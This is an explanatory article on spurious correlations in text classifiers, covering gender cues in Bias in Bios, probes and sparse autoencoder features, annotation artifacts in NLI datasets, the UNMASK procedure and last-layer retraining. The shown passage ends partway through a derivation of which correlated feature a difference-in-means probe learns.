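# Removing Spurious Correlations from Probes and Steering Features in Text Classifiers

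## What is a spurious correlation in a text classifier, and what are probes and sparse features?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "professor" or "nurse". It learns to do this from labeled examples. If every professor in those examples is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier can label them all correctly using only the difference between "he" and "she". Profession is the concept here, the property that the classifier's makers want it to detect. Gender is a cue, a property that accompanies the concept in the training data but does not define it. The link between gender and the label is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.

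Most remedies for this problem need extra labelled examples in which the cue appears without the concept, or the concept without the cue. Some newer remedies instead work with the numbers that a language model computes as it processes text, looking for whatever in them responds to the cue.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

The professors and nurses come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and one of 28 job titles. The job title in that first sentence is the label, and the classifier receives only the text after it. For an invented nurse called Nancy Lee, the remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. People usually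 write such biographies in the third person, so the pronouns also give each text a binary gender label, which De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

In the full dataset, gender and occupation are only partly correlated, but that is enough to skew a classifier's results. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data. A simple classifier based only on which words occur in a text correctly identified 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6 percent of the surgeons it correctly identified.

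Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned the partial link into a complete one. They drew two smaller sets from the biographies. The ambiguous set holds only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set holds equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. With invented counts, the two sets look like this:

| | Men | Women |
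|---|---|---|
| Professors | Ambiguous set: 1,000. Balanced set: 500. | Ambiguous set: 0. Balanced set: 500. |
| Nurses | Ambiguous set: 0. Balanced set: 500. | Ambiguous set: 1,000. Balanced set: 500. |

A classifier that follows the rule "men are professors, women are nurses" labels all 2,000 examples in the ambiguous set correctly. In the balanced set, it labels only the 500 male professors and the 500 female nurses correctly, so its accuracy is 50 percent, the same as chance.

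This classifier makes all of its mistakes on female professors and male nurses, whereas a coin flip would spread them evenly across the groups. Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue reveals the difference. The lowest of these figures, called the worst-group accuracy, is about 50 percent for the coin flip and zero for the classifier. This measure matters most when the test data resemble the training data, when high average accuracy can hide these mistakes. If 1,900 of 2,000 test biographies describe male professors or female nurses, the classifier scores 95 percent on average, but its worst-group accuracy is still zero.

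The same gap appears with subtler cues. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard training data, which crowd workers wrote, words like "never" and "nobody" are much more common in contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues split the data into six groups, by label and by whether a negation word was present, and trained BERT, an earlier language model, on all of them. Training accuracy was at least 99.9 percent in every group. On new text, accuracy averaged 82.5 percent but was 65.7 percent in the worst group. The training set included the rare combinations of label and negation (the smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 examples), and the model fitted them but generalized poorly to new examples.

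The damage was greater on the biographies. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the ambiguous set, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. On the balanced set, its output matched the person's true profession 61.9 percent of the time and their gender 87.4 percent of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 24.4 percent. The two averages can be used to estimate accuracy on the groups behind them. Let *a* be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and *b* the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. The match with profession is (*a* + *b*)/2. The match with gender is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2, because each mistake about a female professor or a male nurse is also a correct guess of gender. Solving gives *a* ≈ 99.3 percent and *b* ≈ 24.5 percent, so the classifier mostly detected gender, with some trace of profession.

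### When is a correlation spurious?

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious when neither causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the height of the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. This definition is awkward to apply to text, because a good classifier should rely on some correlations that are not causal. For example, the words "patient support" in a biography do not make anybody a nurse, but a good classifier should still use them.

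Machine learning researchers therefore tend to define the term in relation to labels. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a pair ⟨*y*, *a*⟩ of a label and an attribute, where the attribute can also occur with other labels and does not determine which label is correct. Each pair defines one group, as in the table above. Sagawa and colleagues describe spurious correlations as "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold".

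Under either wording, someone has to decide what the classifier is for. The labels of the ambiguous set could be used equally well to train a gender classifier, and then the nursing vocabulary would be the spurious part. Marks and colleagues argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody intended it, however well it predicts the labels. That seems right, and it means in practice that we can't distinguish the concept from the cue using statistics computed from the ambiguous set alone.

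### Activations, probes and sparse features

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A biography of 72 tokens therefore yields 72 vectors per layer, but a classifier that labels the whole text needs a single vector. Pooling combines them into one, usually by keeping only the last token's vector, averaging over all tokens, or taking the largest value in each position of the vector. Marks and colleagues averaged the vectors from the second-to-last layer, after finding that using only the last token did slightly worse. Averaging gives more weight to something that recurs through a text, such as a pronoun, than to something that occurs once.

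A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes activations as its input. For a pooled activation *h* it computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a vector of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*, while the language model stays as it was. The weight vector *w* is the probe direction, and the probe's score depends only on how far the activation extends along it.

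Probes can also have more layers, which allows a curved decision boundary. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the reasons for caution about these nonlinear probes. One check is to train the same probe on random labels, which it can fit only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low, so a nonlinear probe's high accuracy may be due more to the probe than to the activations.

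A probe finds one direction, and only for a property that someone has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the form that Marks and colleagues use, the reconstruction is

*h* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*h*) *v*ᵢ + *b* + ε(*h*)

Each *v*ᵢ is a direction of length one, *f*ᵢ(*h*) is the strength of that direction on this token, *b* is a constant vector (not the probe's constant) and ε(*h*) is whatever the sum fails to capture. A sparse feature is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength. Training minimises

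‖ĥ − *h*‖₂ + λ‖*f*‖₁

where ĥ is the reconstruction without the error term. The first part penalises bad reconstructions. The second adds up the strengths, and so pushes most of them to zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common variant that drops the second penalty and simply keeps the *K* largest strengths on each token.

The dictionaries of Marks and colleagues had 64 times as many entries as the activation has numbers. In the model's main stream of activations, which passes from layer to layer, an average token had between 54 and 108 active features, depending on the layer. The error term accounted for roughly 1 to 15 percent of the variance. A cue in the error term belongs to no feature, so switching features off cannot remove it.

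The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and proposes a description. In the biographies, Marks and colleagues found one feature that responds to nursing words such as "RN" and "nurse" and another that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number that the network computes, from a concept, which is a quality that one can put into words. They call a feature interpretable when its values follow the presence of a single concept, which is not true of every feature.

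Two operations let a researcher intervene on activations. Ablation removes something. For a sparse feature, this means setting its strength to zero or to its average over many texts. For a probe direction *w*, it means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

Steering adds a vector to a model's activation *h*, giving *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction and α sets the strength. The model then continues computing from the altered activation, so what it writes may change. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes, *v* can be the weight vector of a trained probe or the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text. It can also be the direction of an SAE feature.

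### Correlated, encoded, used

Three separate claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence: gender correlates with the label, the model represents gender, and the classifier relies on gender.

Whether a cue correlates with the label depends only on the dataset, so we can establish it by counting, as in the table of professors and nurses, without examining a model.

The standard test of whether a model's activations encode a cue is to train a probe for the cue and see whether it beats chance on new texts. A cue can be encoded without correlating with the label. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained natural language inference models on sentence pairs that were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from one such model's sentence vectors with 82.8 percent accuracy, where chance is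 50 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the same type of model started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61 percent.

Deleting explicit gender words does not prevent gender from being encoded. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, with every occupation equally represented among men and women. The classifiers were 65.5 to 68.2 percent accurate. Words such as "husband" and "women" still indicated gender.

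A classifier uses a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and all else stays the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this by removing first names and swapping the gendered words in each biography. Between 4.6 and 12.2 percent of the predicted occupations changed, depending on the type of classifier. If swapping "he" for "she" moves the pooled activation by a vector δ, a linear probe's score before squeezing moves by *w* · δ. The activation encodes the cue if δ is consistently nonzero, but the probe uses the cue only if *w* · δ is also nonzero.

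The biographies show that information can be available to a classifier without the classifier using it. Besides their biased classifier, Marks and colleagues trained one of the same design on the balanced set with the true profession labels. It got 93.0 percent of professions right, and its output matched gender 49.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. Both classifiers used a frozen language model that gave the same activations for the same text, so gender was as available to the second classifier as to the first, which relied on it almost entirely.

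A classifier that has stopped using a cue can start using it again if the cue is still encoded in its activations. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained a language model and a classification layer together on Bias in Bios. They measured bias as the correlation, across professions, between the share of women and how much better the classifier recognised women than men. The correlation was 0.76 when they trained on the original data and 0.32 when they balanced men and women within each profession by discarding the surplus. But gender was nearly as easy to extract from the activations as before (3.57 against 4.12, where higher means easier), and when they retrained only the classification layer, the correlation rose to 0.70.

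"Used" can also mean that the language model itself relies on what a probe finds when doing its own task, which is the sense Belinkov asks about. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this by removing a property from the activations and observing the model's predictions, and finds that a high probe score is a poor guide to whether the model uses the property. Barez and colleagues warn that the predictions may stay the same because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, or change because the removal damaged a neighbouring property. The question is simpler for a classifier that is itself a probe, because its weights can be inspected and it only remains to find out what they respond to.

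### Why more data from the same source does not help

Collecting more biographies can help a classifier that has learned gender only if the concept (profession) and the cue (gender) disagree in some of them. If they disagree in a share *e* of the training texts, then *N* texts contain *eN* exceptions. When *e* is 1 percent, 2,000 biographies contain 20 female professors and male nurses, and 200,000 contain 2,000, which a training method can use. When *e* is zero, there are no exceptions, however many texts are collected. The profession rule and the gender rule then both classify every training text correctly, and because training adjusts the classifier only in response to mistakes, it doesn't favor either rule.

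A held-out test from the same source does not reveal the problem either, because both rules score perfectly on it. In causal inference terms, the data lack positivity, meaning that some combinations of concept and cue have no chance of occurring. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained models that were identical except for the random seed and found that the models behaved differently on inputs that departed from the training data.

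D'Amour and colleagues separate this from another kind of failure, in which the cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The most accurate predictor on those images has to use the ink, so ignoring it lowers accuracy. In the biographies, by contrast, the text after the first sentence is nearly always enough to tell a professor from a nurse, as the 93.0 percent accuracy of the classifier trained on balanced data shows. A classifier that ignored gender would therefore lose little accuracy.

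Profession and gender match perfectly in the labels of the ambiguous set, but some biographies contain little about gender and a lot about work. A classifier does better on these texts if it also uses profession, which may be why the one that Marks and colleagues trained got about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses right. Adding more biographies of the same kind would add more of these texts, but also more in which "she" alone is enough to predict the label.

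Information about which cue is correct has to come from outside the ambiguous set. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) leaves the choice among perfectly aligned cues to whoever sets the task, since any of them could be the right one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes training several models that each rely on different features, so that someone can see the ambiguity and choose. A few labelled examples of female professors and male nurses would also supply the missing information. Without such examples, a person can still judge what the parts of a classifier respond to. Marks and colleagues built the ambiguous set to test a procedure of this kind, called SHIFT.

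## How do researchers find the word patterns that a text classifier relies on?

Marks and colleagues knew that gender was the cue in their biographies because they had built it into the data. Researchers usually don't know in advance which words a classifier relies on and have to search for them. Much of this work concerns natural language inference, where a classifier can score well without doing the task.

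### Words that give away the label

Two widely used datasets for the task, SNLI and MultiNLI, come from the same procedure. A crowd worker reads a sentence, called the premise, and writes three more, called hypotheses: one that is definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that is definitely not true (contradiction). The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a classifier in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. It got 67.0 percent right on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3 percent, and about 53 percent on MultiNLI, where the most common label gets 35 percent. Other datasets have the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference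 Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which hypothesis-only classifiers did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

To see which words were responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) *p*(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when a word and a label occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive when they do so more often. Rare words can get extreme values by luck, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The words with the highest PMI for the contradiction label included "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat".

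These words reflect how people save effort. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Many of the photos show dogs, so a worker in a hurry could contradict the caption by writing about a cat. For entailment, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" and "guitar" with "instrument". The instructions may have encouraged this, because in their example, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. None of the top five contradiction words in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2 percent of the contradictions, so the 67 percent came from many weak cues together, including length, since neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short.

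Full models, which see both sentences, also did much better on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right. On SNLI's test set, the best of three full models labeled 93.4 percent of those pairs correctly, compared with 72.7 percent of the rest. This gap suggests that full models also rely on patterns in the hypothesis, though the pairs without such patterns may simply be harder.

Deleting the examples that create a cue doesn't solve the problem. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. SNLI still contains the original cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction.

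### A pattern that no single word reveals

PMI scores one word at a time, so it cannot find cues that depend on how the two sentences relate. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In the MultiNLI training set, they counted 2,158 examples that support this lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Even the 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation.

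McCoy and colleagues tested the suspicion by building a dataset called HANS, in which the rule is right half the time. They wrote templates and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", though both use the same words. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule, one for hypotheses that copy an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for hypotheses that copy a complete clause or phrase.

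McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four did well on MultiNLI's own test set but answered "entailment" for almost every HANS example. Where that answer was wrong, accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. BERT scored zero on pairs that swap subject and object. Because BERT does well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object, McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data, which contain few examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

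A model may score low on HANS partly because the grammar is unfamiliar, and not only because it relies on word overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, trained RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on MultiNLI and tested it on two sets of high-overlap pairs without entailment. It got 56.2 percent right on the pairs from HANS but 93.6 percent right on those from MultiNLI itself. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors".

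### Is every word that predicts a label suspect?

McCoy and colleagues could call overlap a fallible rule because the meaning of "entails" shows that it can fail. For most words, no definition settles whether a correlation with a label is spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Competency Problems* that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language understanding task is spurious. In their view, even "amazing" should not by itself indicate whether a review is positive, because negation or sarcasm can reverse it. In a dataset that meets this standard, each label is equally likely given any one word, and all the information about the label comes from how words combine.

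Real datasets miss the standard, and Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model of how people produce data. Suppose that half of all possible texts with "amazing" are positive, but contributors discard a share *r* of the negative ones. The positive texts then make up

*p* = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − *r*)/2) = 1/(2 − *r*)

of those that remain. If *r* is 0.2, *p* is about 0.56. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves *p* at 0.56 and only makes the deviation easier to detect, so larger datasets have more words with a detectable bias.

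This suggests a better test than PMI. For a word that occurs *n* times, and that accompanies a label in a share *p̂* of those cases, Gardner and colleagues compute

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

where *p*₀ is the share expected by chance, one third in SNLI. Take an invented word that occurs 20 times, 60 percent of them in contradictions, and another that occurs 20,000 times, 36 percent of them in contradictions. PMI ranks the rare word far higher. But its *z* is about 2.5, which is unremarkable in a vocabulary of 28,000 words, while the common word's *z* is 8. In SNLI, the highest *z* values for the neutral label belong to "for" and "to", which few people would have thought to check.

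Models also learn these weak correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the probability it assigned to contradiction was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. They acknowledge that a single word is an unusual input, so the figure may not carry over to full sentences.

Several researchers objected to treating all words alike. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) gives the example of reviewers who like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" preserves the sentiment, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is likely to fail on new data, because other reviewers may dislike pizza but are unlikely to use "amazing" as an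 insult. Word counts cannot distinguish the two kinds of correlation, so Eisenstein concludes that doing so requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if another fitting word replaced a given word. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label. Both probabilities are low for a director's name in a film review. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, and word overlap is often necessary for entailment but rarely sufficient. A good model should ignore the director's name, but it has to use "not" together with the words around it.

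A model can still learn spurious patterns from data that is balanced word by word. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give the example of a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the standard of Gardner and colleagues. But a model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words as well would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn.

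This dispute is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and they grant that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews. Eisenstein's view seems the better guide for practical classifiers. On that view, a word is suspect if removing it would not change the correct label. Researchers can test whether a trained model relies on such a word by removing it and checking whether the prediction changes.

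### UNMASK: proposing, counting and editing

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search and then run this test. They apply their procedure to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI.

A language model, GPT-4o, first reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. One test is true when the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, and another when the hypothesis is more than one and a half times as long as the premise. Code can compare the two sentences, which a list of single words cannot do, and it returns the same result every time. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 examples. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched each pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrote any code that didn't. Removing duplicates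 and broken code left 172 patterns.

For each pattern and label, Ravuru and Srivastava then make a two-by-two table that counts examples by whether they contain the pattern and whether they have the label. The figures they report for negation words correspond to a table in which about 158 of 500 contradictions and 139 of 1,000 other pairs contain one. The odds of containing a negation word are 158 to 342 among contradictions and 139 to 861 among other pairs, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if pattern and label were unrelated.

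With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 such tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 26 would be significant even if no pattern were related to any label. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the patterns it keeps. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and keeps the first *k*. A pattern must then pass again on the 30 percent of examples held out from the first round. They rank the remaining patterns by a combination of odds ratio, coverage (the share of the label's examples that contain the pattern) and precision (the share of examples with the pattern that have the label), and keep the top ten.

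The steps so far examine only the dataset. To test whether a model uses a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava first take examples that contain the pattern but don't have its associated label, and check that the model still tends to predict that label. All ten patterns passed this check on both models. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without access to the intended label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this kind of check an invariance test, because a change irrelevant to the label should not affect the prediction.

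A pattern counts as exploited if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same verdicts for all three random seeds. Five of the ten are shown here, with the effects measured on BERT:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Change after removal | Exploited by |
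|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 points | BERT |
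| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 points | Neither |

The results include all the overlap and negation cues from the earlier studies. GPT-4o's training data may well have included those studies, so this is better evidence that the later steps work than that the search can find previously unknown cues.

A strong correlation in the data need not be a shortcut in the model, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as proof of this, is weak evidence for it. Judging by the pattern's coverage and precision, its odds ratio of 10.01 comes from about six held-out examples, five of them contradictions. The editing test used only 27 pairs and, by their own estimate, had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The drop on BERT, 7.4 points, was nearly as large as the drop for negation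 words, which were tested on 421 pairs. The row above is better evidence, because its pattern has an odds ratio of 5.39 and removing it from 78 pairs had almost no effect on RoBERTa (*p* = 0.91).

### The sentiment control

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on two sets of movie reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where they expected it to find nothing. The counting stage selected ten patterns from each set, nearly all of them lists of sentiment words such as "superb" and "excellent". The average odds ratio was about 5, higher than for most of the MultiNLI patterns. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough for the editing test, and BERT exploited none of them. The average drop in probability was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. These runs used a single random seed.

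This result probably reflects how the edits work, not that BERT ignores sentiment words, which would be a strange way to classify reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava do write at one point of correlations that models "have learned to ignore". But an edit that removes "superb" has to keep the review positive, so other words must still express the praise, and BERT recognizes those too. The test would then measure how far a prediction depends on particular words beyond the meaning that the edit preserves. If so, the control supports Eisenstein against Gardner and colleagues, because a word can correlate strongly with a label and be harmless.

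The test is less helpful on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. Both models relied on all ten selected patterns, and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 66.8 points in the run that Ravuru and Srivastava show. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so although the test shows that the classifier depends on these words, someone still has to decide whether it should.

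### Retraining the last layer

Once a pattern is confirmed, the code that detects it can group the training examples by label and by whether the pattern is present. Ravuru and Srivastava retrain the classifier on an equal number of examples from each group.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces the simplest method, deep feature reweighting. This method retrains only the last layer of a neural classifier on a small dataset with balanced groups and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The last layer is linear, so it is in effect a linear probe on the activations below it.

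It works when the network has learned the concept as well as the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They took a network pretrained on other images and trained it on pictures in which bird and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on pictures that mixed birds and backgrounds, but 94 percent when a plain gray background replaced the scenery. The network could tell the birds apart, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

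Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. When they retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers, worst-group accuracy improved on several benchmarks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that last-layer retraining also needs a balanced set. People normally have to label the cue to build one, but UNMASK replaces those labels with code.

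This worked well on CivilComments. Annotators marked which comments mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. The eight identities and two labels combine to make 16 groups. For BERT, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 58.97 percent without debiasing to 71.84 percent, while average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 percent. For RoBERTa, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.66 to 72.12 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1 percent with groups labeled by hand, so the automatic groups seem about as good.

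The same method failed on MultiNLI, where retraining BERT's last layer lowered accuracy by 3.4 points without improving robustness. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the dataset's cues are spread over three labels and are too entangled for a single layer to reweight.

A product of experts helped. A small model receives only information about which patterns are present, and training combines its predictions with the main model's, so the main model gains little from learning what the small one already predicts. With extra weight on rare combinations of pattern and label, this method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.41 to 64.99 percent and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by about one point. LEACE, which erases directions from the activations, lowered BERT's MultiNLI accuracy by about 15 points.

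BERT improved on HANS, but much of the problem remained. When the hypothesis copied a continuous stretch of the premise but did not follow from it, accuracy rose from 1.4 to 19.3 percent, still far below chance. On pairs with plain word overlap, it rose from 9.5 to 55.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points across three random seeds.

### Why mutual information found only insults

On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava found that UNMASK's elaborate search turned up identity words that a simple PMI ranking missed. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none belonged to any of the eight identities. Six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained identity words, which covered Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, white and LGBTQ, but not male or female.

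PMI ranks insults highly because, for a fixed label, it orders words by the share of their occurrences that carry the label, regardless of how often they occur. Suppose that 10 percent of comments are toxic. An insult occurs in 1,000 comments, 700 of them toxic, and an identity word occurs in 10,000 comments, 3,000 of them toxic. Comments with the insult are toxic at seven times the average rate and those with the identity word at three times, so the insult ranks higher. But the identity word occurs in 2,000 more toxic comments than chance predicts, and the insult in only 600 more. Identity words have a lower toxic share because they also occur in thousands of harmless comments, which are the ones a biased classifier gets wrong.

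PMI also scores each word separately, while UNMASK can test many words for religions or ethnic groups together. GPT-4o also had an advantage here because it was prompted for patterns that are not essential to the task and had probably learned that identity words are a common problem in toxicity data.

Whether UNMASK's patterns work better than PMI's depends on the retraining method. With last-layer retraining on BERT, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.97 percent to 64.80 with groups based on PMI words, 68.19 with PMI words that passed UNMASK's statistical filter, and 71.84 with UNMASK's own patterns. The filtered PMI words included no identity words, but they still produced more than two thirds as much improvement as UNMASK's patterns. Much of that improvement may come from balancing the labels, because toxic comments are a minority in the data and the original classifier did worst on toxic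 comments that mention Christians. With a product of experts, PMI's insults did better than UNMASK's patterns, at 69.34 percent against 65.96.

### What the procedure misses

UNMASK can find only patterns that a line of code can express. If a classifier relied on a topic or writing style that no word list or length threshold captures, UNMASK would miss it, and its results would not show the gap. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot responses. In one part, responses of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. This part may contain no surface cues, or it may contain cues that code cannot describe.

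The edits are also a weakness because when several patterns occur in the same example, GPT-4o removes them together. The measured drop is therefore at best an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. In one example, the premise states that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis denies it "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. This single edit counts as removing four patterns, including negation, even though "cannot" is a negation. It passes only because the list of 21 words includes "can't" but not "cannot". A human reviewer who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern.

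Finally, the procedure needs training examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. It uses these examples both to check a model's reliance on the pattern and to form balanced groups. MultiNLI and CivilComments contain plenty of them. The ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses contains none, so grouping its examples by label and the presence of "she" would leave two of the four groups empty and make balancing impossible.

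## Which of two correlated features does a probe learn?

The labels in the ambiguous set can't separate profession from gender, yet the classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on it mostly followed gender. Which property a linear probe learns from such labels depends mostly on the geometry of the activations. To a first approximation, the probe follows whichever property changes the activations more.

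### The larger difference wins

The difference-in-means probe is the easiest to analyze. It averages the activations of each class, takes the vector from one average to the other as its direction *w*, and classifies a text by which side of the midpoint its activation falls on along *w*.

Suppose that only two things vary between texts, so that each activation, measured from the midpoint, is

*h* = *c a*_c *u* + *s a*_s *v*

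Here *u* and *v* are directions of length one at right angles to each other, *u* for the concept and *v* for the cue. The sign *c* is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and *s* does the same for the cue. The numbers *a*_c and *a*_s are the distances that concept and cue move the activation. In an ambiguous set *c* always equals *s*, so the two class averages are *a*_c *u* + *a*_s *v* and its negative, and *w* = 2(*a*_c *u* + *a*_s *v*). A text with the concept but without the cue has the activation *a*_c *u* − *a*_s *v*, and its score is

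*w* · *h* = 2(*a*_c² − *a*_s²)

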